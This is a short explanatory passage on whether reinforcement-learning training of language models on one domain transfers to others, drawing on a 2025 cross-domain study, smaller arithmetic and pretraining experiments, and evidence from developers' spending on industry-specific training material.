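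In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one kind of problem does not always improve its scores on others. They assembled 92,000 problems from six areas and used them to train open models with reinforcement learning. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose readily even when the training problems came from other areas. Scores on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model was trained on those kinds of problem. The researchers point out that the first three areas are common in pretraining text and the other three are not.

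That is the opposite of what we would hope for from a general reasoning ability, which should help a model most where it has least experience. It suggests that practice in one area mainly helps a model use what it already knows in another. In a smaller experiment, training a Qwen model on one altered rule of arithmetic made it worse at the others. But earlier training on English text halved the number of examples that small networks needed to learn about zero, which is some evidence for transfer. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and transfer may increase with size.

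Leading developers' spending is indirect evidence about larger models. According to Epoch AI, they are investing heavily in practice material for particular industries, which they would need less if training in one field greatly improved performance in others. But they might buy it even if skills transferred very well between fields, because a company that wants the best model for accountants benefits from accounting practice either way.
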